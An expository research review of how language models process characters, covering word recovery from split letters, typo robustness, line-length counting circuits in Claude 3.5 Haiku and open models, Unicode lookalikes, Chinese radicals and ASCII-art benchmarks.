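Llama recovers more words than Qwen but loses 36 points of accuracy, while Qwen loses two. How early a model recovers words seems to matter more than how many it recovers. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the models with stronger recovery in the early layers lost less accuracy, but they were also larger. Comparisons between families are less clear, since Mistral-7B loses 58 points with a recovery curve broadly like Qwen's. Qwen may also hold some words in a form that doesn't resemble their rows in the embedding table, and this method would miss them.

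Models probably learn to put split words back together from ordinary text, which contains many rare words, names and bits of code that are normally split into several tokens. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* credits Kaplan and colleagues (2025) with the finding that early layers merge the pieces of a word into something close to the embedding it would have as a single token. A word split into single letters is an extreme case of the same task.

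### Removing the recovered word

Recovery scores show only that the words are decodable. To find out whether the model uses them, Yang and colleagues removed them. For each standard token, they took its row **w** in the model's final matrix and subtracted that direction from the hidden states **h** at the token's characters:

**h** → **h** − (**h** · **w**) **w**

This removes exactly the part of **h** that lies along **w** if **w** has length 1. For a longer **w**, the formula as written would subtract too much. They did this in every layer from a chosen starting layer through the last.

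Accuracy dropped sharply when the removal started in the early layers and hardly at all when it started late. In Llama, removing the quarter of the words that it recovers early greatly reduced accuracy, but removing the many words that it recovers later made little difference. By the later layers, the model seems to have already extracted the information it uses from them.

The experiment supports a causal role for recovered words, but some of the pattern would arise whatever was removed. A removal that starts early alters more layers than one that starts late, so it should do more damage. Removing an unrelated direction as well would show how much of the drop is specific to the word, but Yang and colleagues describe no such comparison.

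One test of how models combine characters into words blocked attention among the characters of the same word and left all other attention intact. Accuracy fell substantially when the block started in the early layers and much less when it started later. Blocking this attention in only the first five layers lowered the recovery scores in all three models.

Given the question "What is the capital of France?" in separate characters, a model assigned "Paris" a probability of 99.98%. When Yang and colleagues blocked attention among the six letters of "France" only, the probability of "Paris" fell to 18%, followed by "Rome" at 17%, "Berlin" at 12% and "Madrid" at 7%. The top answers were still capitals, so the block had not simply broken the model, but the model could no longer reliably identify the country.

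### Typos and inserted characters

These experiments left the text itself unchanged. Models do much worse when the characters change too. Zhuo and colleagues measured both effects on the same mathematics problems. One test only separated the characters, while the other also added an invisible character after each one, a technique meant to stop people from pasting exam questions into a chatbot.

| Model | Standard tokens (%) | Separate characters (%) | With invisible characters added (%) |
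|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 91.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 10.0 |

Some models lose far less accuracy than these. DeepSeek-Reasoner's fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%. A model can recover some of the loss by first writing out the problem without the extra characters. Qwen tried this in about two thirds of its answers and Llama in only 5%. When the prompt included one worked example of this step, Qwen's accuracy rose to 78.8% and Llama's to 50.8%.

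Ordinary typos also reduce accuracy. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) altered one character in 10% of the words in a prompt. Replacing the character with one from a neighbouring key lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on GSM8K from 84.5% to 70.6%, and swapping two adjacent characters lowered it to 56.9%. Adding fillers such as "um" had almost no effect. For GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, neighbouring-key typos lowered the average score on four benchmarks from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning. The drop was larger with reasoning, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

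Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the damage from typos to the way they break words into unusual tokens. Their controlled test gives this only weak support. Llama-3.1-8B solved 64.2% of 500 problems with wrong-key typos and 66.2% when the problems were instead padded with harmless words to the same length, a difference of ten problems. With swapped characters it solved 68.2%, more than with the padding. It is also unclear why typos did so little harm in this test, when the same typo rate had lowered the model's score from 69.8% to 51.8% and 42.0% in the main experiment.

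Results on separate characters also count against this explanation. Character-level tokenization breaks up every word, and it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 13 points in Zhuo and colleagues' test and by 16 in Zheng and colleagues'. Typos in a tenth of the words lowered it by 18 to 28 points in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment. The set-ups differ, but broken-up words alone seem unlikely to account for the larger loss. Typos also destroy information. Zhu and colleagues found that the failures on GSM8K mostly involved numbers, and if swapped digits turn 48 into 84, no reader can recover the original problem.

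Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked at neurons inside the model to separate the effect of a typo from the effect of splitting a word into more tokens. The typo "youneg" becomes two tokens, you + neg, so they compared it both with the intact "young" and with the correct word in two pieces, y + oung. They selected the 0.5% of neurons that responded more strongly to typos than to either control. They then tested the smallest Gemma 2 model on naming a word from its definition. Switching these neurons off lowered accuracy from 86% to 73% when the definition contained a typo, but also from 100% to 84% when it didn't, so these neurons do more than handle typos.

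Most of this evidence is about English. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that typo benchmarks mostly change whole visible characters, but Korean typists usually mistype one of the letters that make up a syllable block.

### Scrambled letters

People can read a sentence fairly easily when the inner letters of its words are out of order. One reason is that few English words differ only in the order of their inner letters. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) sorted the inner letters of all words in the British National Corpus, so that "form" and "from" became the same string. This affected only 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct words, or 0.12%. When they sorted all the letters, including the first and last, the share was 1.27%.

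These shares understate the problem because common words are more likely to be affected. The 1,372 words occur 1,828 times each on average, or 2.5 million times in total, in a corpus of about 100 million words. Sorting all the letters raises the total to about 36 million occurrences, more than a third of the text.

Context resolves most of these cases. Sperduti and Moreo hid the ambiguous word and had BERT choose between the candidates, and it chose correctly about 97% of the time in both conditions. But the rest of each sentence was intact, and the context would be harder to read in a fully scrambled text.

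Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, gave three Llama models scrambled words such as "relatinioshp". At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the scrambled word's last token and the hidden state of the intact word. The two states started out unrelated and became more similar from layer to layer. By the last layer, the similarity was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but only about 0.5 when all of them were. These models also seem to recover words gradually, though less completely than Gemma does.

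Replacing the surrounding words with blanks hardly changed these scores, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on the form of the word and very little on context. That may hold only for the words they chose, which all had at least ten letters. Words that long are rarely anagrams of another word, so the model doesn't need context to identify them. Pairs like "form" and "from" would better test whether models use context.

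## Tracking position on the line

Models often fail to count the r's in a word, but many of them keep a fairly good count of the characters on the current line. They need this count to predict text that wraps at a fixed width, such as archived emails, source code and court rulings, where the correct next token is a line break whenever the next word would not fit. Tokens are not labeled with their lengths, so models have to learn them.

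Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, tracks its position on the line. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within a fixed width, which ranged from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

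### An example at 40 characters

Gurnee and colleagues use the opening of the Gettysburg Address as an example, with lines of at most 40 characters, including spaces and punctuation.

| Line | Characters | Characters if the next word were added |
|---|---|---|
| Four score and seven years ago our | 34 | 42 |
| fathers brought forth on this continent, | 40 | 42 |
| a new nation, conceived in Liberty, and | 39 | 49 |
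| dedicated to the proposition that all | 37 | 41 |

The model also has to infer the line width, since the text doesn't state it. The first line shows that 34 characters fit and 42 do not. The second line raises the lower limit to 40, so the width must be 40 or 41, and the third line does not narrow this further. Adding "men" after "all" would bring the fourth line to exactly 41 characters. Even someone who counted perfectly could not be sure whether to break the line before "men", so some errors on this task are unavoidable.

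Much of the analysis uses a passage with a line width of 50 characters, in which the model has to identify a chemical element as well as count characters to decide whether to break the line. In the version that Gurnee and colleagues print, the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so the model should write the word.

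### Adding up token lengths

The character count starts from the token embeddings. Gurnee and colleagues compared the embeddings of tokens 1 to 14 characters long and found the lengths arranged roughly in a circle.

This seems to conflict with a result from Acharya and colleagues. Their probes on a word's own tokens predicted its length no better than a simple predictor given only the word's set of letters. But long words usually contain more different letters, so the set of letters is a good guide to length. The tokens may therefore contain a good deal of information about length, but no more than the set of letters does. The studies also differ in that Acharya and colleagues looked at the lengths of whole words, while counting characters along a line requires the lengths of tokens.

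An attention head can't directly add these lengths because its weights over earlier positions always sum to 1. It computes an average instead, and the average length of the tokens on a line does not grow as the line gets longer. Several heads in Haiku's first layer get around this by using the previous line break as a reference point. Each of these heads attends only to the line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, until the line break is out of its range.

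Suppose a head attends to the line break for *s* tokens and can then reach *r* tokens further. Tokens average about four characters, so its two extreme estimates are

- 4 × *s* characters while it attends fully to the line break
- 4 × (*s* + *r*) characters once the line break is out of range

With *s* = 4 and *r* = 8, the head's estimate rises from 16 to 48 characters. The head then raises the estimate if the recent tokens are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter. One head's estimate is crude, but other heads switch at different distances, so the sum of their outputs rises more smoothly. Heads in the next layer repeat the procedure with this estimate as an additional input.

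Gurnee and colleagues measured the accuracy of these sums with R², the share of the variation in the true counts that an estimate accounts for:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the true counts)

The five most important heads in the first layer reached an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers together reached 0.97.

### A curve instead of a number line

To find out how the model represents the count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. In those dimensions, the averages form a curve a little like a coiled spring, with neighbouring counts next to each other. An automatic method for splitting hidden states into simpler parts, called features, found ten features that cover this curve. Each is active over one range of counts, and the ranges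 get wider as the counts get higher.

A linear probe on the full hidden state after an early layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. Another set of probes, which chose among the 150 possible counts, had a typical error of about 5 characters. These results are consistent, because if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, their variance would be about 1,875, and an R² of 0.985 would leave a typical error of √(0.015 × 1,875), or 5.3 characters.

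A linear probe can read the count even if the model stores it along a curve shaped like a coiled spring, because the probe can use position along the spring's long axis. The linear probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

The coils are useful because the model has to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two positions using a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers element by element and adds the results. If the model stored the count *i* and the width *k* as single numbers, the dot product would just be *i* × *k*. A count of 49 with a width of 50 would give 2,450, while a count of 25 with a width of 100 would give 2,500, so no fixed score would mean that the line is nearly full.

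If the count and the width are points on a circle instead, the dot product depends on the angle between them:

score = cos(2π(*i* + *ε* − *k*) / *T*)

Here *T* is the number of characters in a full turn, and *ε* is an offset that the head creates by rotating one set of points. The score is highest when *i* = *k* − *ε*, so with *ε* = 5 it peaks five characters before the end of the line, whatever the line's width.

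A single circle gives a very broad peak, which more dimensions can sharpen. The table shows the scores for a circle that takes 150 characters to complete a turn, for a second circle that turns three times as fast, and for the average of the two. (These circles are a simplified illustration, not measurements from Haiku.)

| Characters from the peak | Slow circle | Fast circle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
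| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| 50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The average falls much faster near the peak than the slow circle does, but rises again further away. Gurnee and colleagues found the same rebound, which they call ringing, in Haiku's count. The rebound does little harm because attention gives the highest score much more weight than the others.

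A curve also helps with precision. On a number line, keeping 149 and 150 as far apart as 1 and 2 would require a large range of values. Models also rescale their hidden states between layers, which would squeeze the high counts together. On a curve, all the points can be about equally far from the centre and still differ clearly in direction. Giving each count its own dimension would also separate them, but it would take 150 dimensions instead of six.

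### Deciding whether the next word fits

At each line break, Haiku's hidden state contains the length of the line that just ended. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they call boundary heads, that compare this length with the current count as described above. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly as long as the last one.

One boundary head is not enough to estimate the space left on a line, because its output can be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses about three together, each with a different offset, which gives a much clearer estimate. Gurnee and colleagues did not find out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width.

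In the last step, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the network, these two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so they can serve as the axes of a graph on which a straight diagonal line separates words that fit from words that don't. "Aluminum" needs 9 characters including its space, but only 8 remain, so it falls just on the side where the model should break the line.

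On real text, this simple rule separated line breaks from other positions with an AUC of 0.91. This means it gives a random line break a higher score than a random position without one 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the mistakes are unrelated to counting, since the model may expect the wrong next word.

Haiku also uses the position of a line break to predict the next word. If a line ends six characters short of the limit, the next word must have at least six letters, because a shorter word would have fitted. Gurnee and colleagues found features that respond to how early the previous line ended, which can help the model rule out short words at the start of a new line.

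### Removing and changing the count

To test whether the model uses the character count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that contain it from an early layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions. Removing the count dimensions made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed them elsewhere. Removing the dimensions for the space left on the line had the same effect.

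In a finer test, they changed the count on the "aluminum" line, where the true value is 42. They subtracted the average hidden state for the true count and added the average for another count *c*:

**h** → **h** − **μ**₄₂ + **μ**_c

They did this in three early layers, at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for letter counts, because the character count can be decoded, the model uses it, and it affects where the model breaks lines.

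Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to make the model miscount. Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the string "@@". In files that record changes to code, this string marks a place where a count might sensibly restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" passage without changing the length of the line, the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. They compare the effect to visual illusions in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter.

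They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs only moderately lowered the probability of a line break, which was originally 79%. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly pairs used in code or as separators, such as ">>" and "||". Pairs that drew more attention away from the line break generally lowered the probability more, which fits the proposed mechanism. The illusion also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter. The model tended to judge a line by the text after the "@@", as if the count had restarted there.

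### The same count in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same count in open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted a line break in the right place, and trained linear probes on every layer. The last column of the table shows what share of the variation between the averages for different counts can be captured in three dimensions.

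| Model | Correct line breaks (%) | Best layer for the probe | R² at that layer | In three dimensions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9 | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8 | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1 | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4 |
| GPT-2 | 12–20 (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8 |

Size alone does not explain these differences. The largest GPT-2 model has about 1.5 billion parameters but found only 19.7% of the line breaks, while Pythia-410m, with about a quarter as many parameters, found 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more, especially the amount of formatted text. A model also needs more than a decodable count to find line breaks, since the probe did about equally well on the two Pythia models but the larger one found far more.

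The open models also represent the count along a curve. Probes never did best in their first two layers, whereas Haiku's count is already accurate there. Three dimensions capture nearly all of the variation in most of the open models, while Gurnee and colleagues needed six to capture 95% of it in Haiku. Some of these differences may come from the line widths tested, because Sinii and Balagansky used a single width of 150 and Gurnee and colleagues mixed many widths.

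Testing only one width also makes the shape harder to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the curve completes one turn in about 155 characters, almost exactly the range of counts in the test. The method that finds the main dimensions tends to turn any smooth progression into waves whose length depends on the range measured, so the single turn may come partly from the analysis.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this suspicion in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They found a similar spiral in Llama-3.1-8B, again in three dimensions at layer 5, but it did not make a second turn when they extended the character counts to 300. An ideal spiral accounted for 69% of the variation up to 150 characters, but only 18% up to 300.

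Llama does use this count, whatever its exact shape. When Todd and colleagues removed the three main dimensions, the model's average error at a width of 150 rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had no effect.

They also tested whether a cleaner spiral would make the model better at breaking lines. They fine-tuned its early layers to move the hidden state for each count towards its place on an ideal spiral, without training the model on line breaks. They trained other versions to move the hidden states towards a straight line, or to predict the correct line breaks.

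| Training | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5 |
| Counts evenly spaced on a straight line | 8.4 |
| Probe reads the exact count | 7.9 |
| Counts on an ideal spiral | 7.3 |
| Ordinary training on line breaks | 4.6 |

The spiral did best among the three methods that train only the count, but the straight line came close. This is modest evidence that a curve works better. The comparison is imperfect, because a model trained towards a straight line in one direction can keep its original curve in the others. The improvement also depended on more than the spiral. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved spiral alone into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.

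### Counting down to other endings

Where a sentence ends, like where a line breaks, can depend on length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. They found three attention heads in one layer whose combined output grows as the sentence approaches the requested length. As in Haiku, each head responds most at a different distance from the end.

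The same heads also work when the model has to infer the length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, followed by a third. They replaced the hidden states at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from a prompt whose strings were 10 to 24 characters long. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The hidden states at the closing marks therefore contain the target length, much as those at line breaks contain the line width in Haiku. The match between position and target also had the same curved form.

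To find other uses, the researchers searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled their output at the last words of a fixed-length sentence. The examples included the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, haiku lines and cells in tables drawn with ordinary characters. The researchers picked these examples by hand and did not switch the heads off in them. The search is good evidence that the heads respond in many settings, but only the experiments on sentences and strings tested their role directly.

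### Brackets, indentation and tables

Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku also represents row and column numbers in tables on curves like the one for its character count. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for such curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. The table gives the range of results across the three models. Its last column is the number of dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variation between the average hidden states for different values.

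| Property | Probe accuracy on new text (%) | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Table column | 98–100 | 1 |
| Indentation of Python code | 94–95 | 2–3 |
| Table row | 75–82 | 1–4 |
| Depth of nested brackets | 53–57 | 1 |

A fifth property, the rough size of a number, needed four or five dimensions and showed no clear order. Bassi and Tomar conclude that properties a model can read directly from the current token, such as bracket depth and table column, have simple one-dimensional representations. This explanation is doubtful because the same closing bracket can occur at any depth, and a column's number depends on how many separators came before it on the line.

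The bracket result has other weaknesses. The probe was almost perfect on its training data but right only a little more than half the time on new text, where guessing would be right about 9% of the time. The average hidden states for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so the single dimension may mostly separate text outside any brackets from text inside them.

Bassi and Tomar also replaced the three main dimensions for each property with those from a token that had a different value for that property. Probe accuracy on indentation fell by 49 to 67 percentage points, but it barely fell when they replaced random dimensions. This confirms that the information is concentrated in the main dimensions. But they measured only the effect on the probe, not on the text the model then wrote, so the experiment does not establish that the models use these representations.

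### Why models learn to count characters but not r's

None of these studies compares counting the characters in a line with counting a particular letter in a word, so any explanation of the difference is an inference. The most plausible one is that training rewards counting the characters in a line far more often. Counting them helps the model predict the token that ends each line of wrapped text, whereas the number of r's in a word hardly ever affects what comes next.

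Gurnee and colleagues describe line breaking as a natural task for models trained on ordinary text, and say that even tiny models can do it with enough context. They cite *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), which sorted 10,000 confident predictions of a very small Pythia model into 400 groups of related skills. One group consisted of line breaks in fixed-width text. The researchers chose the number of groups, so the grouping does not rank the skills. The paper also proposes that models learn skills roughly in order of how often they are needed for prediction. The researchers demonstrated this on an artificial task, but for language it remains a hypothesis.

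The tasks also differ in difficulty. To track its place on a line, a model needs only the length of each token, and a typical error of 5 characters matters only when the next word barely fits or is slightly too long. To count the r's in "strawberry", it has to pick out a specific letter and get the total exactly right. Training models of the same size on equal amounts of wrapped text and letter-counting text would help separate the effect of reward from the effect of difficulty.

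A model can track length without being good at stating it. The open models that Larni and colleagues tested often gave the wrong length for words made of many tokens. Wrapped text trains a model to use a rough count to decide where to break a line, but never requires it to write that count as a number.

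## The shapes of characters and pictures built from them

A model needs only the lengths of its tokens to track its position on a line. The shape of a character is harder to learn because neither the character's token nor its code number describes what the character looks like.

### Identical letters with different codes

The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same but have different codes. A tokenizer that starts from bytes receives the single byte 97 for the Latin letter and the pair 208, 176 for the Cyrillic one, so the two share no bytes. According to *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026), modern tokenizers have learned efficient merges for Cyrillic, but these mostly help when Cyrillic letters are next to each other. A Cyrillic letter inside a Latin word breaks the usual merges on both sides.

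The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of "pаypаl", in which both a's are Cyrillic but the name looks unchanged to a person. The all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре" looks like "scope" but shares no characters with it.

The Unicode Consortium maintains a table for identifying strings that people could confuse. It maps each character to a standard lookalike, such as Cyrillic "с" to Latin "c", or "œ" to "o" followed by "e". Two strings count as confusable if they become identical after these replacements and a few other steps. Filters can use the table to repair altered text, but a language model has to learn the pairs from its training data.

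### What text can teach about lookalikes

A model could link two characters because they occur in similar contexts. Serbian is a good test case, since people write it in both alphabets and the two versions of a sentence have no tokens in common. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared 30 sentences in both alphabets in five Gemma 3 models. The comparison used features like those that track line position in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If *A* and *B* are the sets of features active at the end of each version, their overlap is

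J = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The same sentence written in the two alphabets had an average feature overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. If every sentence activated 100 features, the pairs would share about 73 and 44 features, respectively. Paraphrasing a sentence within one alphabet gave an overlap of about 0.54, so changing the words altered the features slightly more than changing the alphabet did. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap rose from 0.50 to 0.65 for the same sentence in the two alphabets and fell from 0.42 to 0.21 for unrelated sentences.

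This link depends on meaning, not on shape, and in Serbian the two can conflict. The Cyrillic "р" looks like a Latin "p" but corresponds to "r", and "с" looks like "c" but corresponds to "s". The Cyrillic "а" both looks like and corresponds to the Latin "a". A model that learned to match the alphabets from Serbian text alone should connect "р" with "r" rather than "p".

Substitutions in casual writing are more closely tied to shape. People write "h3llo" because a 3 resembles a backwards E. *Phonetic and Visual Priors for Decipherment of Informal Romanization* (2020) studies Russian typed in Latin characters, which writers choose partly by sound and partly by appearance. To help an older kind of model decode such text, the researchers supplied likely pairs from keyboard layouts and from Unicode's table of lookalikes, which pairs the Cyrillic "Ю" with the Latin "lO". A large language model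 could learn many such substitutions from examples, since "h3llo" occurs in much the same contexts as "hello". It would then know that one character can replace another, but not what either looks like, and it would have no information about pairs that nobody uses.

Zimmerman, Hudon and Cramer (2023) argue in *A blind spot for large language models* that a model can't derive the shapes of letters from the way words occur together. Written descriptions of letters, which also appear in text, partly get around this by stating the shape outright. But a model that can repeat a description may still be unable to use it. In an example from Lee and Lim's *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024), ChatGPT correctly described an H as two equal vertical lines joined by a centred horizontal one. Although this description is enough to work out that the letter is symmetric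 about its horizontal axis, ChatGPT then said it would not be symmetric if folded along that axis.

That is one exchange with an old model. Lee and Lim's larger test tells us little about shape, because none of its ten tasks depends on what a letter looks like. The tasks include picking out palindromes, rhymes and sentences with an extra capital letter. Six text-only models scored between 45% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%, but they had to infer each rule from 50 labelled examples, which may have been the harder part.

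There is little direct evidence about what language models know of the shapes of single letters. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, and all of them had trouble with special Unicode styles such as letters inside circles. People read these easily by their shape, and the models evidently had no good substitute for it, though the unusual tokens that such characters produce could also explain the errors. Models that receive images can struggle with shapes too. *GlyphPattern* (2024) tested vision models on visual patterns in many writing systems. GPT-4o did best when the description of a pattern mentioned a familiar character, as in "resemble the letter E", while patterns based on the number of pen strokes were difficult.

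### The parts of Chinese characters

Chinese allows a more direct test, because most characters consist of smaller parts. The character 花 ("flower") has 艹, which indicates a plant, above 化, which hints at the pronunciation. The code for 花 doesn't show either part. In *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters*, Wu, Stratos and Xu (2024) recorded the parts of 14,648 characters, all of which they call radicals. They asked models from 2023 and 2024 to name each character's radicals in order. The table gives the percentage correct when the models received only text.

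| Model | First radical | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 70.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 57.9 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.1 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 5.6 | 1.0 | 7.6 |

The steep drop suggests that the models relied on meaning. The first radical often indicates a character's general meaning, so a model could predict 艹 for most plants without any information about how the character looks, much as a letter probe can predict that an adverb contains a y. Some of the difficulty also arises because more than a third of the characters are hardly ever used. On a set of more common characters, Claude 3 named the character from its radicals and their positions 40% of the time.

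The models had also learned some facts about the form of characters. Claude 3's estimates of the number of strokes in a character were off by 1.3 on average, compared with 3.1 for always giving the most common number. Dictionaries give this information, and Wu and colleagues think it likely that the training data also included written discussions of radicals. *Phun-Bench* (2026) fits this explanation. It finds that language models generally beat people at giving the pronunciation of Chinese characters, which text often spells out, but notes that they often fail to break characters into their parts.

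Adding a picture of the character made the multilingual models much worse at naming radicals. Claude 3's accuracy on the first radical fell from 70% to 9%, and GPT-4's from 58% to 10%. Baidu's Chinese-English model, Ernie-4, named the first radical in 41% of the pictures and the second in 34%. That is a far smaller drop, as one would expect if the model read the radicals from the image. But its percentages are consistent with a test of only about 39 characters, so they are rough estimates.

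*CNM-BERT* (2026) used the same dataset to test small models that receive a written breakdown of each character along with its token. On characters missing from the vocabulary, the model with breakdowns scored 76.0 for identifying how the parts are arranged, while models with tokens alone scored at most 14.0. This gap probably exaggerates the problem for large language models. The small models with tokens alone have no way to identify a character missing from their vocabulary, but a tokenizer that starts from bytes can encode every character.

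### Why a vertical line is hard to follow

A picture in ASCII art depends on both the shapes and the positions of its characters. The invented example below shows a vertical line made by placing a # in the fifth column of every row, where ␣ represents a space. The middle column shows one way a tokenizer might split the rows.

| Row | Possible tokens | Token containing the # |
|---|---|---|
| ␣␣␣␣# | ␣␣␣ + ␣# | Second |
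|␣␣# | + ␣ + ␣# | Third |
| o--o# | o + -- + o + # | Fourth |

Where a person sees an unbroken line, the model receives two different tokens for the #, at three different positions in their rows. To work out that the #s line up, it has to add the lengths of the preceding tokens in each row and compare the totals. Real drawings require a lot of this addition. Those collected in *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) average 636 characters but only 263 tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer, or about 2.4 characters per token.

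Models can count characters along a line, but the count that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku was typically off by about 5 characters. That is accurate enough for wrapping a line of prose but not for aligning strokes one character wide. The count is more precise near the start of a line, so narrow drawings should be easier.

### Naming what a drawing shows

Jia and colleagues turned their drawings into a test with 3,526 questions, which they also call ASCIIEval. The drawings are by human artists and cover 359 concepts. The model chooses what each drawing shows from four options. The wrong options come from the same category as the right one, so if the drawing shows a dog, the other options are also animals. The researchers removed words from the drawings so that the text could not give away the answer. Three people who each answered 100 questions averaged 98.3%.

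*ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a second benchmark, has 5,135 drawings in 752 classes. It also offers four options, but gives no human score. The table shows accuracy averaged over concepts or classes. "Text" means the model received the characters, and "image" means it received a picture of them.

| Model | ASCIIEval, text (%) | ASCIIEval, image (%) | ASCIIBench, text (%) | ASCIIBench, image (%) |
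|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 87.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini | – | – | 62.4 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7 | 83.1 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.3 | 40.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.2 | – | 31.9 | – |

Guessing gives 25%, so GPT-5 closed 42% of the gap between guessing and human performance with text input and 86% with image input. The best open model on ASCIIEval's text version, DeepSeek-V3, scored 35.9%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores reflect what models could do in 2025.

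GPT-4o scored 37 points higher on ASCIIBench than on ASCIIEval when given the drawings as text, but almost the same on both when given them as images. If ASCIIBench had easier drawings or answer options, the image scores should differ too. GPT-4o's training text may have included more of ASCIIBench's drawings, next to captions that named them. Both benchmarks took drawings from public websites, so neither can show whether a model recognizes a drawing's shape or has memorized the drawing. Drawings that had never been online would be a better test.

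Models did better on small drawings when given text, and on larger ones when given images. Jia and colleagues suggest that small drawings fit their distinctive features, such as a dog's nose and mouth, into a few neighbouring characters, which a model can recognize without lining up any rows. In a large drawing, the same features are spread over many rows. As images, larger drawings look more like ordinary pictures, but accuracy levelled off or fell beyond about 800 characters.

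A training experiment also suggests that models rely on short character patterns. Ordinary fine-tuning on ASCII art did not improve Qwen3-8B, which scored 28.3% before and 26.2% after. When the training answers also contained GPT-5's explanations of what each part of the drawing represented, the score rose to 35.7%. Jia and colleagues think the model learned to recognize and combine memorized fragments rather than to perceive the whole drawing better.

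### Reading letters made of characters

*Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) tested whether letters drawn in ASCII art could serve as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to tell people from programs. A script generated 500 random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits and drew each in one of more than 50 ASCII typefaces. The models had to return the string, which they couldn't get right by a lucky guess as they might with a drawing of a dog. Six models received the drawings as text, and none got a single string completely right. The table shows how similar three of these models' answers were to the correct strings.

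| Model | Similarity, text (%) | Similarity, image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.4 | 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.5 | 28.2 |

With image input, only Gemini scored above zero on exact answers, at 0.16%. That is less than one of the 500 strings, so the figure must come from more than one run or contain an error.

The scoring is strict, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a model can't read any of the letters. A model that got each character right 55% of the time would return an eleven-character string without a mistake only about once in 700 attempts. The models also ran on default settings, and Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2 answered in about two to three seconds on average when they received text, which leaves little time for written reasoning. In a single extra example with the highest thinking setting, Gemini 3 Pro took more than 145 seconds and got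 one character right. Chong did not measure how well people do, so some of the typefaces may be hard for them too.

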